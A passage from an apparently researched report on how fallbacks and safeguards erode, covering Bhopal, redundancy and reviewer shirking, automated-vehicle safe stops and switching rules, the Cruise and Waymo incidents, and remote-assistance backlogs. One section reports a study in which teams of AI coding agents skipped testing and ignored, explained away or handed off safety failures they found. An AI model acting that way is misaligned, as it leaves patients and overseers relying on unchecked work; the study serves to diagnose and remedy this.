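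Having several layers of protection can hide the drift. Suppose a plant has ten demands a year and four independent safeguards, each of which misses 10% of the demands. It should expect one accident in 1,000 years. With three safeguards it should expect one in 100 years, with two it should expect one in ten years, and with one it should expect one a year. Managers who removed a safeguard each year would have about a 90% chance of getting through the first two years of cuts without an accident, so those cuts would probably appear safe.

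The disaster in the Indian city of Bhopal is the standard example. On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a toxic liquid used to make pesticides, at a plant run by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary. The liquid overheated, and the gas that escaped killed thousands of people. Managers had shut down the tank's refrigeration system months earlier. A scrubber meant to neutralise escaping gas was on standby, and a flare tower meant to burn it was out of service, waiting for a new section of pipe. The water sprays meant to knock down any remaining gas couldn't reach the height at which it came out.

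At Bhopal, the refrigeration, scrubber and flare were out of service for related reasons. The plant was losing money, and its managers had cut staff and maintenance. If each safeguard had been out 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three would have been out together only 1 time in 8,000. Rasmussen counts Bhopal among the accidents that came from drift under cost pressure rather than a coincidence of independent failures.

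Engineers have questioned whether the scrubber and flare could have handled so large a release even in working order, so poor design was probably also to blame. Union Carbide maintained that a worker had deliberately put the water in the tank, which others dispute. Even if sabotage started the reaction, it would not explain why so many safeguards were out of service.

### Near misses as evidence of safety

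People often take near misses as reassurance rather than as warnings, which makes drift less likely to correct itself. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of a space mission. Participants rated a manager whose mission had escaped disaster by luck about as highly as one whose mission had gone well. People who knew about earlier near misses also made riskier choices. In later experiments with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people became more cautious when the description stressed how close the disaster had been.

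A near miss is usually more bad news than good, even though something stopped the accident. Suppose a manager thinks it equally likely that an AI fails on 1 task in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and equally likely that its reviewer misses 1% of failures or 50%. On the next task, the AI fails and the reviewer catches it. The odds are now 100 to 1 that the AI has the higher failure rate, but only about 2 to 1 that the reviewer has the 1% miss rate. The manager should raise their estimate of how often a failure will get through by about a third, from 1.3 to 1.7 per 10,000 tasks.

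### Why more guards can mean less security

After a near miss or a disaster, organisations often add people. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan warned against doing this automatically. Experts were then urging the United States to post more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Sagan gave three reasons why adding guards might backfire. An extra guard might be working for the attackers. Guards might shirk because they expect a colleague to act. And managers who feel better protected might take more risks.

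*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) models shirking in a team whose members independently look for the same error and are all punished if nobody finds it. The more people there are, the less each one's effort matters, so each tries less. Whether the team gets better or worse at finding the error depends on how much effort people save by relaxing a little.

If effort costs e²/2 in this model, adding a second reviewer can make the fallback worse. When the punishment multiplied by the chance of an error is 0.8, a lone reviewer chooses e = 0.8 and misses 20% of errors. With two reviewers, each chooses e = 0.44, and together they miss 31%, even though their judgements are independent. Tests of each reviewer working alone would not reveal the problem, because reviewers reduce their effort only when they know that someone else is checking.

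Sagan's own illustration is more extreme. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) shows how much it depends on the way each added guard is assumed to reduce everyone's effectiveness. Sagan starts with a guard who is 75% effective and subtracts 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness for each guard added. Bunn instead multiplies it by 0.85 each time. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

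| Number of guards | Sagan's assumption | Bunn's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Bunn finds the alternative more plausible, because many sites around the world use large guard forces and the people who run those sites evidently don't think their guards are useless. Larger teams also have advantages that Sagan's calculation leaves out. Guards who think they could win are less likely to run away, and a site with more guards can require two people to be present for critical tasks. But Bunn does not claim to know the true curve. No public data showed how strong these effects were, so Bunn recommended measuring them in mock attacks.

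Simulation has not settled the question either. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) models officials who keep hiring guards until security reaches the level they want. In the model, shirking alone made the hiring inefficient but did not reduce security. Infiltration did reduce it, particularly when supervision failed to keep up with the number of guards, and shirking made the damage worse.

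### Shared responsibility among AI agents

AI agents don't get tired or save effort for themselves the way Cheng's reviewers do, but teams of them can still leave a safety problem to somebody else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same model. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient within $1,000. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

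With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models.

Srinivasan and colleagues then used another model to read the transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover the problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Differences in testing, discovery and attempted repair statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The researchers did not assign these behaviours at random, so that figure does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

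Having agents review each other's code did not work reliably, with or without instructions to look for safety problems. A shared group chat helped some models but was not reliable either. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system also failed to close the gap. The most effective remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the project manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. Averaged over the five models, this combination raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 32 percentage points, compared with 26 for the safety lead alone and 15 for the specification alone. The specification did not make agents test more, but Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder more cautious within its own part of the program.

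The problem seems to arise partly because developers train agents to stay within their assigned tasks, which often makes the agents safer. But if no agent's task includes the safety of the whole system, a well-behaved team may neglect it. Assigning that job to a particular agent can fix this, but bonuses would not.

The results were weaker on another task, building a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. The combined remedy helped again, though only partly for Opus 4.6, and shared responsibility explained much less of the difference. The study covered only Claude models and treated the single agent's choice as correct, although a hospital might reasonably prefer a different balance between cost and missed cases.

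### Organisations that resist drift

Some organisations, such as air traffic control centres and aircraft carriers, run dangerous operations for years with very few accidents. Researchers who study these "high-reliability organisations" reject the idea that drift is inevitable. *It's time to step it up* lists the features they credit: overlapping skills and responsibilities, free exchange of information, regular testing and training, and a variety of viewpoints. Staff also tend to treat small failures as warnings, unlike people's response to near misses in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments.

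Sagan warns about overlapping responsibility. The two views are compatible if people share the ability to act but each knows which job is theirs, much as the AI teams did better with a named safety lead. Pressure to produce doesn't have to displace safety, either. *Multilevel Job Demands and Resources* describes production and safety as separate goals and notes that some organisations prioritise both.

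This research shows that organisations can resist drift, but it is less clear how well its lessons transfer to an idle fallback. Researchers picked these organisations because their records were good, so it is hard to tell which habits produced them. The crew of an aircraft carrier may practise landings many times a day, whereas a reviewer of a very reliable AI may wait years for a serious failure. A navy also has no competitor that can undercut it by training less. Rasmussen thought that organisations could counter drift, mainly by making the boundary of safe operation visible to the people approaching it and teaching them how to cope there.

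## Safe stops and switching rules in automated vehicles

A driverless car's fallback is usually software that brings the vehicle to a stop. Unlike a human backup driver, who can get bored or forget how to drive, the software does not get worse when it sits idle. But it can become inadequate as the automated driver improves, because the operator lets the car drive faster and in more places, and a stop that was safe on a quiet street may be dangerous on a freeway.

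### From slowing down to stopping in the lane

Such a vehicle tries to reach a minimal risk condition. FAME's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in a European glossary, defines this as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". The vehicle gets there by performing a minimal risk manoeuvre.

*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 possible reasons for starting a safe stop, including a sensor fault, a lost radio connection, flash ice and events that the designers never considered. The vehicle may also be about to leave its operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times of day its developers designed it for.

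The vehicle's options depend on what still works. The table runs from the most demanding option to the least.

| Option | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with reduced function, such as at lower speed | Nearly everything | Another failure while the vehicle is still in traffic |
| Leave the highway or drive to a parking spot | Steering, positioning and perception, perhaps for minutes | The same, along an unplanned route |
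| Stop on the shoulder or at the kerb | Steering, and a view to the side and rear | A collision while changing lanes, or no free space |
| Stop in the lane | Brakes, and enough steering to follow the lane | Traffic from behind hits the stopped vehicle |
| Brake in a straight line | Brakes | The same, and the vehicle leaves its lane in a bend |

A vehicle that continues with reduced function can gain time, but it is not in a minimal risk condition under FAME's definition because it is still moving. Where and how quickly it should stop depends on its surroundings. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* gives the examples of a car with a sensor fault on a highway, which stops on the hard shoulder, and a slow shuttle, which stops immediately.

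A minimal risk condition is only the least risky state available in the circumstances, as Kröger and Brettin point out, so reaching one does not make the vehicle safe. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes an attainable condition, which takes the limits of the automated driving system into account, from an expected one, which does not. If a car's software can only brake in its lane, a car that stops there beside an empty shoulder reaches the attainable condition but not the expected one. In 2022, the engineering body SAE used the attainable meaning in J3016, the standard that defines its levels of automation. Under that meaning, a fallback that can do very little still counts as a success.

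### Who performs the fallback at Levels 3 and 4

At SAE Level 3, the system drives within its operating domain, but a person in the driver's seat must take over when the system requests it. At Level 4, the system performs the fallback itself, so nobody on board needs to be able to drive.

A Level 3 system therefore relies on a fallback driver who may have been reading email. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for automated lane-keeping, generally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the vehicle starts a minimal risk manoeuvre. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the vehicle covers 300 metres in that time. The system has to drive safely over that distance even though something is wrong, and it must be able to stop if the driver never responds, so it needs an automatic fallback as well as a human one.

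At Level 4, people usually become involved after the stop. Kröger and Brettin report that under ISO 23793-1, an international standard on these manoeuvres, resuming the trip always requires human interaction. German rules let a remote operator suggest a different manoeuvre to the stationary vehicle. In Switzerland, only a driver on the spot may move a vehicle that cannot leave by itself. Kröger and Brettin found no rules on how to remove a vehicle whose fault persists. A stopped vehicle may be standing in traffic until someone moves it or a remote operator answers its request.

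### What the new UN rules require

A UN forum on vehicle rules approved two regulations for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 covers the approval of vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate agreement that includes the United States. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, says each country is expected to start adding such a regulation to its own rules, or to notify the forum if it cannot.

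Regulation No. 185 is still a draft, because a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives governments six months from 30 July 2026 to object to it. It will fail if more than a fifth of the parties object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, however, said the regulation would enter into force in about a month.

The UN rules use the term "mitigated risk condition", which is more accurate than "minimal risk condition" because a stop can reduce risk without minimising it. The rules divide automated driving features into two types. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that ADSF-1 features need a fallback user who can resume control, and ADSF-2 features do not. If the fallback user is missing or fails to respond, the vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition by itself.

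The rules set out when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how or where, according to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed text from the UN commission that hosts the forum. The vehicle is expected to be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and the document's examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) says that after leaving the operating domain, both types of feature must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules.

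Much is left to the manufacturer's safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough. The European Commission's proposed *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would encourage manufacturers to explain why they chose particular fallback tests and how many they ran. The proposal removes references to statistical methods for choosing the number of tests. This allows testing to vary sensibly between a shuttle and a truck, but it also allows a manufacturer to run too few tests.

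Manufacturers must also monitor vehicles in service and report certain events, including a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one is necessary. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on how to explain this duty, notes that the regulation does not require a report when a vehicle stops in an unsafe place, a term the regulation does not define, or when a vehicle comes into conflict with other traffic while reaching the condition. SAE seems to have raised this to keep the guidance from going beyond the regulation, not to criticise the gap.

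Most of the harm could fall within this gap. Suppose a vehicle's fallback fails to stop it on 1% of demands, and each failure does harm H. Suppose also that a completed stop does 2% as much harm on average, because another vehicle occasionally hits the stopped car. The expected harm per demand is then 0.01 × H from failed stops and 0.99 × 0.02 × H, or about 0.02 × H, from completed ones, so about two-thirds of the harm comes from stops that count as successes. Regulators may hear of the resulting crashes by another route, but under this duty they would not learn of a car that stopped just beyond a blind bend and happened not to be hit.

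The rules may still change. A British paper from September 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, leaves open how to define the condition, how to assess its risk and what duties follow a stop.

### Switching while a simple controller can still recover

A safe stop must also begin in time. The best-known design for ensuring this is Simplex, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Engineers call the broader approach runtime assurance because the system checks its safety while it runs.

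Simplex pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network, with a simple controller that engineers can verify. The capable controller is the primary and the simple one is a conservative fallback policy. A switching rule decides which of them is in charge by repeating four steps many times a second:

1. Measure the vehicle's position and speed, and the distance to anything in its path.
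2. Work out the worst state the primary could put the vehicle in before the next check.
3. Calculate whether the simple controller could still stop safely from that state.
4. If it could, leave the primary in charge. If not, switch now.

If the measurements, the calculation and the simple controller are sound, the primary can then make any mistake without causing a crash. The safety argument no longer depends on the primary's failure rate, p.

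For an obstacle that isn't moving, the third step comes down to a stopping distance. If the vehicle travels at speed v, the brakes take t seconds to act, and the vehicle then slows at a constant rate a,

switching distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a)

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a vehicle at 20 m/s travels 10 metres before the brakes act and 33 metres while braking, so it must switch about 43 metres from the obstacle. The last column repeats the calculation for a slippery road, where the vehicle can brake at only 3 m/s².

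| Speed | Switching distance at 6 m/s² | Switching distance at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 13 m | 22 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 43 m | 77 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 90 m | 165 m |

The time between checks slightly increases the distance at which the vehicle must switch. If the system checks ten times a second, a vehicle at 30 m/s travels 3 metres between checks, so it must switch at 93 metres rather than 90.

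Real fallbacks have more steps that can be delayed. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called transferability, the vehicle's ability to hand control to a fallback and reach a minimal risk condition before a fault becomes dangerous, without creating new hazards. For each test, developers would record how long the vehicle took to detect the fault, start the fallback and reach the final state, as well as where it stopped. For a success rate to count as evidence, the developer would also have to state the type of fault, the part of the operating domain and the number of tests.

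Simplex can also fail when a single cause affects both the primary and its safeguards. If the switching rule gets its distances from the same perception software as the primary, an obstacle that the software misses will not trigger a switch. A separate radar helps, but only with obstacles that radar can detect. Several of the reasons Kröger and Brettin list for starting a manoeuvre also make it harder. Flash ice, for example, can make a stop necessary while multiplying the stopping distance.

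### How a better driver outgrows its fallback

Suppose a company designs a fallback for city streets, with its own sensor that detects obstacles up to 60 metres away. At 20 m/s, the vehicle needs 43 metres to stop. The primary system then improves, and the company raises the top speed to 30 m/s. If the fallback first detects a stationary truck at 60 metres, the vehicle travels 15 metres before the brakes act and hits the truck at 19 m/s, or about 68 km/h.

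The fallback's conditional miss rate, q, has risen because the demands are harder, although the fallback itself has not changed. With this sensor, the fallback can stop in time from speeds up to 24 m/s with good grip and about 17.5 m/s on the slippery road. The company could cap the speed at those values or fit a better sensor, but improving the primary would not help.

Driving in new places can have the same effect as driving faster. Suppose a pull-over succeeds on 99% of demands where there is a shoulder and on 40% where there isn't. If demands are spread evenly over the distance driven and 1% of that distance has no shoulder, q is 1.6%. If the company expands until 20% of the distance has no shoulder, q rises to 12.8%. To offset this, the primary would have to fail an eighth as often per kilometre.

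Shinde and colleagues propose detecting such changes by comparing the fallback a vehicle is designed to have with the one it achieves in a particular setting. They grade both from T0, a seamless transfer, to T3, no usable fallback. A truck designed for T1, for example, might achieve only T2 where parked vehicles block the shoulder. If the gap is one grade, the developer must qualify the claim, test further or keep the vehicle out of that setting. If the gap is two or more grades, the claim is invalid there unless the developer changes the design or the operating domain.

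The grades are only a proposal and have no agreed thresholds yet. Three of the paper's six authors work for Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company. Even so, grading each setting separately is clearly better than using a single success rate, because an average would hide the stretch without a shoulder.

### Pressure to switch later

A cautious switching rule can be almost unusable in traffic. If the rule assumes that the car ahead might stop dead, a vehicle at 30 m/s must stay 90 metres behind it, a gap of three seconds. Drivers on busy freeways often leave one or two seconds, and they will pull into a gap of three. Each time one does, the rule makes the vehicle brake although nothing has gone wrong. These spurious activations are dangerous because hard braking in fast traffic can cause the kind of crash the rule is meant to prevent.

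The obvious remedy is a less pessimistic assumption about how hard the car ahead can brake. If it can brake at no more than 8 m/s², the required gap falls from 90 metres to 34. If it can brake no harder than the vehicle behind it, at 6 m/s², the gap is only 15 metres. A robotaxi could hardly use a freeway without some assumption of this kind. These assumptions hold nearly all the time, but they fail when the car ahead hits a stationary truck.

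Other changes are harder to defend. Suppose engineers respond to complaints about needless braking by assuming that the vehicle can brake at 8 m/s² instead of 6. At 30 m/s, the switching distance for a stationary obstacle falls from 90 metres to 71. If the road then allows only 6 m/s², the vehicle hits the obstacle at 15 m/s. The change would look harmless after a year in which no emergency required the fallback, as with the finance manager who raised the limit on held payments.

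The US Air Force faced this trade-off with the system that automatically pulls an F-16 fighter up before it hits the ground. Its designers ranked not impeding the pilot above avoiding a collision, so the system waits until almost the last moment when it can still save the aircraft. This seems reasonable, since pilots may switch off a system that keeps interfering. Waiting that long works only if the designers know precisely what the aircraft can do.

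An operator can also reduce needless switching by improving the fallback. Cutting its delay from 0.5 seconds to 0.2 shortens the stopping distance by 9 metres at 30 m/s, without any new assumption about the road. Another option is a milder first response, since a vehicle that slows early when its view shortens or a car pulls in ahead may never need to brake hard. Both take more work than editing a number in the switching rule, so changing that number should require the same approval as changing the brakes.

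### When the pull-over did the harm

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching roughly 7 mph, before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

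The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the car's software had wrongly classified it as a side impact. The software was programmed to clear the lane after a side impact. The car had already stopped, but it moved again to reach a position that usually carries less risk.

Pulling over instead of stopping in the lane was generally a reasonable choice. A car that stays in its lane after a minor bump may cause a second crash, and San Francisco's fire department had complained that year about driverless cars blocking its vehicles. But pulling over requires more information than staying still, namely what the car hit and where that person or object is now. The Cruise car's perception system had got both wrong, so the primary system and the fallback failed for the same reason.

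After a collision, an automated vehicle should move only if the chance that someone is under or against it, multiplied by the harm of dragging them, is smaller than the expected harm of staying put. If dragging a person does 10,000 times as much harm as blocking a lane does on average, the car should move only when that chance is below 1 in 10,000. A car that has no way to detect a person underneath it can rarely establish that the chance is so low after hitting a pedestrian.

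California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a crash. In its recall filing, the company estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, road testing alone would be unlikely to reveal the flaw before somebody was hurt, but a staged test with a dummy on the ground could have revealed it in an afternoon.

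The crash also does not show that stopping in the lane is always safer, because the risk depends on the speed of traffic. On a street with traffic at 10 m/s, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 23 metres to stop after seeing a stationary car. On a freeway at 30 m/s, the same driver needs 120 metres. Stopping in a freeway lane can therefore be deadly, especially at night or beyond a bend, even if the same stop would only be a nuisance on the street.

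### Closed lanes on California's freeways

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a different problem after it began carrying passengers on freeways. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass a police traffic break on a Bay Area freeway. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back while crews clear the road ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

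*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo says none led to a collision or an injury. The California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) attributes the ban to incursions that continued despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions.

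A car that does not recognise a lane closure will not begin a minimal risk manoeuvre in response, however good its brakes are. The braking rule would not help much either, because a closed lane may be empty for the next 90 metres and have workers further on. In the terms of the break-even rule, the fallback misses this failure because nothing signals a demand.

Even a car that detected its mistake would have had trouble finding a good place to stop. Pulling onto the shoulder, the usual response on a freeway, can be wrong where people are working on the road or directing traffic. Inside a closure, the crew may be working on the shoulder, and a car that stops in the lane blocks their vehicles. During the traffic break, the Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder, and the police had to block the shoulder too.

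The safeguard that did work was outside the cars. After the ban, Waymo took its vehicles off freeways nationwide, which affected the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Rivers reports that Waymo then issued two recalls, each covering what appears to be its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and the remedy for now is to remove freeway driving. The other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of November.

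Shinde and colleagues recommend restricting the operating domain when the evidence falls short of the claim. The ban did this, but it came late, nearly six weeks after the first incident. If the first eight incidents were evenly spaced, a preset limit of three closed-lane entries would have ended freeway driving in mid-October.

The freeway ban seems justified even though nobody was hurt. Rivers notes that Waymo says its cars are in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but a fleet-wide average is weak evidence about a small new part of the operating domain. If 2% of a fleet's miles are on freeways and dangerous failures are ten times as frequent there, the fleet's overall rate rises by only 18%, which could easily disappear in ordinary variation. Eleven entries into closed lanes in under six weeks are better evidence about freeway driving than millions of miles on city streets. The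 ban does have a drawback, because cars kept off the freeway must take local streets, which have more pedestrians and junctions. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction lasts until Waymo corrects the problems, so Waymo can regain freeway access by showing that it has corrected them.

### What to retest when the operating domain grows

An operator that expands its service usually tests whether the primary system can drive in the new setting. It also needs to test how the fallback performs there after the primary has failed. For a fleet that moves from streets at 20 m/s to freeways at 30 m/s, the main checks are as follows.

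| What to retest | What may have changed on the freeway |
|---|---|
| Stopping distance against sensor range | The vehicle needs 90 m instead of 43 m, and 165 m on a slippery road |
| Places to stop | Some stretches have no shoulder, and workers may occupy others |
| Harm from a completed stop | Following drivers need about 120 m to avoid a car stopped in the lane |
| Detection that the vehicle should not be there | Closures and traffic breaks replace the street signs it knows |
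| Switching thresholds | Short gaps between cars cause more needless braking |
| Behaviour after a collision | Staying put is riskier, but moving can still drag a person |
| Recovery of the stopped vehicle | Help takes longer to arrive and must work beside fast traffic |

Some of these results also apply in other cities. Brakes that stop a car from 30 m/s in Phoenix will do so on a similar dry road in Los Angeles, so the operator need not repeat every test in every city. Knowledge of local driving practices is less transferable. Hogan recalls from experience that California's traffic breaks confuse even human drivers who have recently moved there.

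The checks also interact. A longer-range sensor may solve the stopping-distance problem but react to more harmless objects, which adds to the pressure to loosen the switching rule. Retraining the primary can require a retest even if the map and speed limit stay the same, because a better controller can make an unchanged safety monitor less effective, as Terrosi and colleagues found in simulations.

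The operating domain can grow without anyone deciding to expand it. When a road crew closes two lanes overnight, every car on that route enters a setting that perhaps nobody has tested. An operator can prepare by staging closures on a test track and by keeping cars away from roadworks listed in official data. For unlisted closures, the car needs a rule it can apply without interpreting the scene, such as slowing down and staying behind any vehicle with flashing lights.

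## Remote operators and surges in requests for help

A driverless car that cannot work out how to proceed can send a question to a person in a control room. This is called remote assistance. Remote operators don't have to watch a car that almost never fails, so they lose much less vigilance than safety drivers do. But companies staff control rooms for the usual number of requests, and a single event can make hundreds of cars need help at once.

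### How a request works

Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the job at Aurora, a self-driving truck company, to that of a dispatcher who advises a human driver. The details vary between companies, but a request usually goes through five steps:

1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure, and sends a request. It may stop first or keep driving.
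2. Software assigns the request to a free agent with the right training.
3. The agent looks at video from the car and, at some companies, the path it proposes to take.
4. The agent answers a question, approves the proposed path or suggests another.
5. The car's software checks the advice against its sensor readings, then follows or rejects it.

The agent then moves on to the next request, which may come from a car in another city.

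In remote driving, a person steers and brakes from a distance in real time, so any delay in the connection is dangerous. If signals take 250 milliseconds each way, a car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) travels 7.5 metres between sending a picture and receiving a command, even if the person reacts instantly. With remote assistance, the car drives itself and can brake for a cyclist without waiting for a remote command.

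Some companies also allow limited remote driving. According to Tesla's letter in the same collection, its operators can take direct control of a robotaxi as a last resort, once it has slowed to 2 mph or less, and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

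### What seven companies told Senator Markey

These letters answer questions that US Senator Edward Markey sent to seven companies on 3 February 2026. Waymo told him that it had about 70 agents on duty at any time, half in the United States and half in the Philippines. It called its ratio of operators to vehicles confidential, but also said its fleet had more than 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 vehicles per agent, though not all of the vehicles would be on the road at once.

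*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares how long signals take to travel between vehicle and agent.

| Company | One-way delay |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Waymo | 150 ms for US centres, 250 ms for centres abroad |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to agent, 80 ms back |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed |

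Markey's office considers these differences a safety concern and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, though it acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. A quarter of a second hardly matters when a car is stopped at a junction. The wait for a free agent can be far longer, and the companies disclosed much less about it. Waymo said only that the average time from request to answer is a matter of seconds, and did not say how long the wait becomes on its worst days.

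All seven companies refused to say how often their agents intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent replies. May Mobility argued that companies measure sessions differently, so comparisons could mislead. These objections have some merit, since a company whose cars often request confirmation may be more cautious. But nobody outside Waymo can judge whether 70 agents are enough without knowing how many requests arrive at the busiest times.

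Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026, because its cars had become better at avoiding them. These shares don't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell, but the agents' work had changed almost completely in four years, so training based on the 2022 requests would leave them poorly prepared.

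Waymo also said in its letter that improvements to its software had reduced the number of requests per mile, and that it would adjust staffing accordingly. This is reasonable on ordinary days, but it can leave too few agents for a surge, as with the pavement robots stranded by snow.

### The San Francisco blackout

Something similar had already happened to Waymo on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Smart Cities Dive. Traffic signals went dark across the city.

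Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also sent a remote agent a confirmation check before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, and that a spike in these checks created a backlog. A Waymo manager later told city supervisors that the cars coped with the early part of the blackout. As it continued into the evening, more cars sent checks, responses slowed, and some cars remained stopped at intersections (The Voice of San Francisco).

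Waymo's data for the state regulator show 1,593 stoppages of two minutes or more in the affected area, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the area between noon and 11 pm, or about two stoppages per car. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently because it counted each stoppage as a separate vehicle.

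Some of the stoppages had ordinary causes. Waymo said in a filing to the regulator that cars also stop for congestion or behind another stationary vehicle, and that it could not always tell whether a stopped car had needed an agent's help. In some cases, the vehicle in front may have been another Waymo. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed robotaxis blocking one another in pictures from that day.

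People had to retrieve cars in person in at least 63 cases. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, but Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, told supervisors that responders had moved many. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

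City dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor himself eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive. Waymo suspended service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed service on Sunday.

Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers on the emergency line. That line was the city's fallback for when a car blocked an ambulance. This was a common-cause failure, because the event that stranded the cars also made the line almost useless.

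Waymo was slow to release details. In January, it declined to tell a state commission how many cars had stalled or when, citing trade secrets (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). In March, it still would not tell the supervisors how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

### How a few more requests can overwhelm the agents

Without Waymo's real request rates, we can use invented ones to illustrate how the backlog could have formed. Suppose 800 cars each drive for 5 minutes between requests and stand still until they get an answer. Suppose also that there are 70 agents, who each take 1 minute to answer a request.

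If nobody had to wait, each car would send a request every 6 minutes, which makes 133 requests a minute. The agents can answer only 70, so a queue forms. It stops growing once so many cars are standing in it that the rest send only 70 requests a minute. Each car then gets an answer every 800 ÷ 70 = 11.4 minutes. It spends 5 of those minutes driving and 1 with an agent, so

average wait = 800 ÷ 70 − 5 − 1 ≈ 5.4 minutes

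At any moment, about 350 cars are driving, 70 are being helped by an agent and 380 are waiting for one. The table shows what happens to the same cars and agents at other request rates.

| Driving time between requests | Agents busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 8 of 70 | Almost none |
| 20 minutes | 38 of 70 | Almost none |
| 10 minutes | Nearly all | About half a minute |
| 5 minutes | All | 5.4 minutes |
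| 2 minutes | All | 8.4 minutes |

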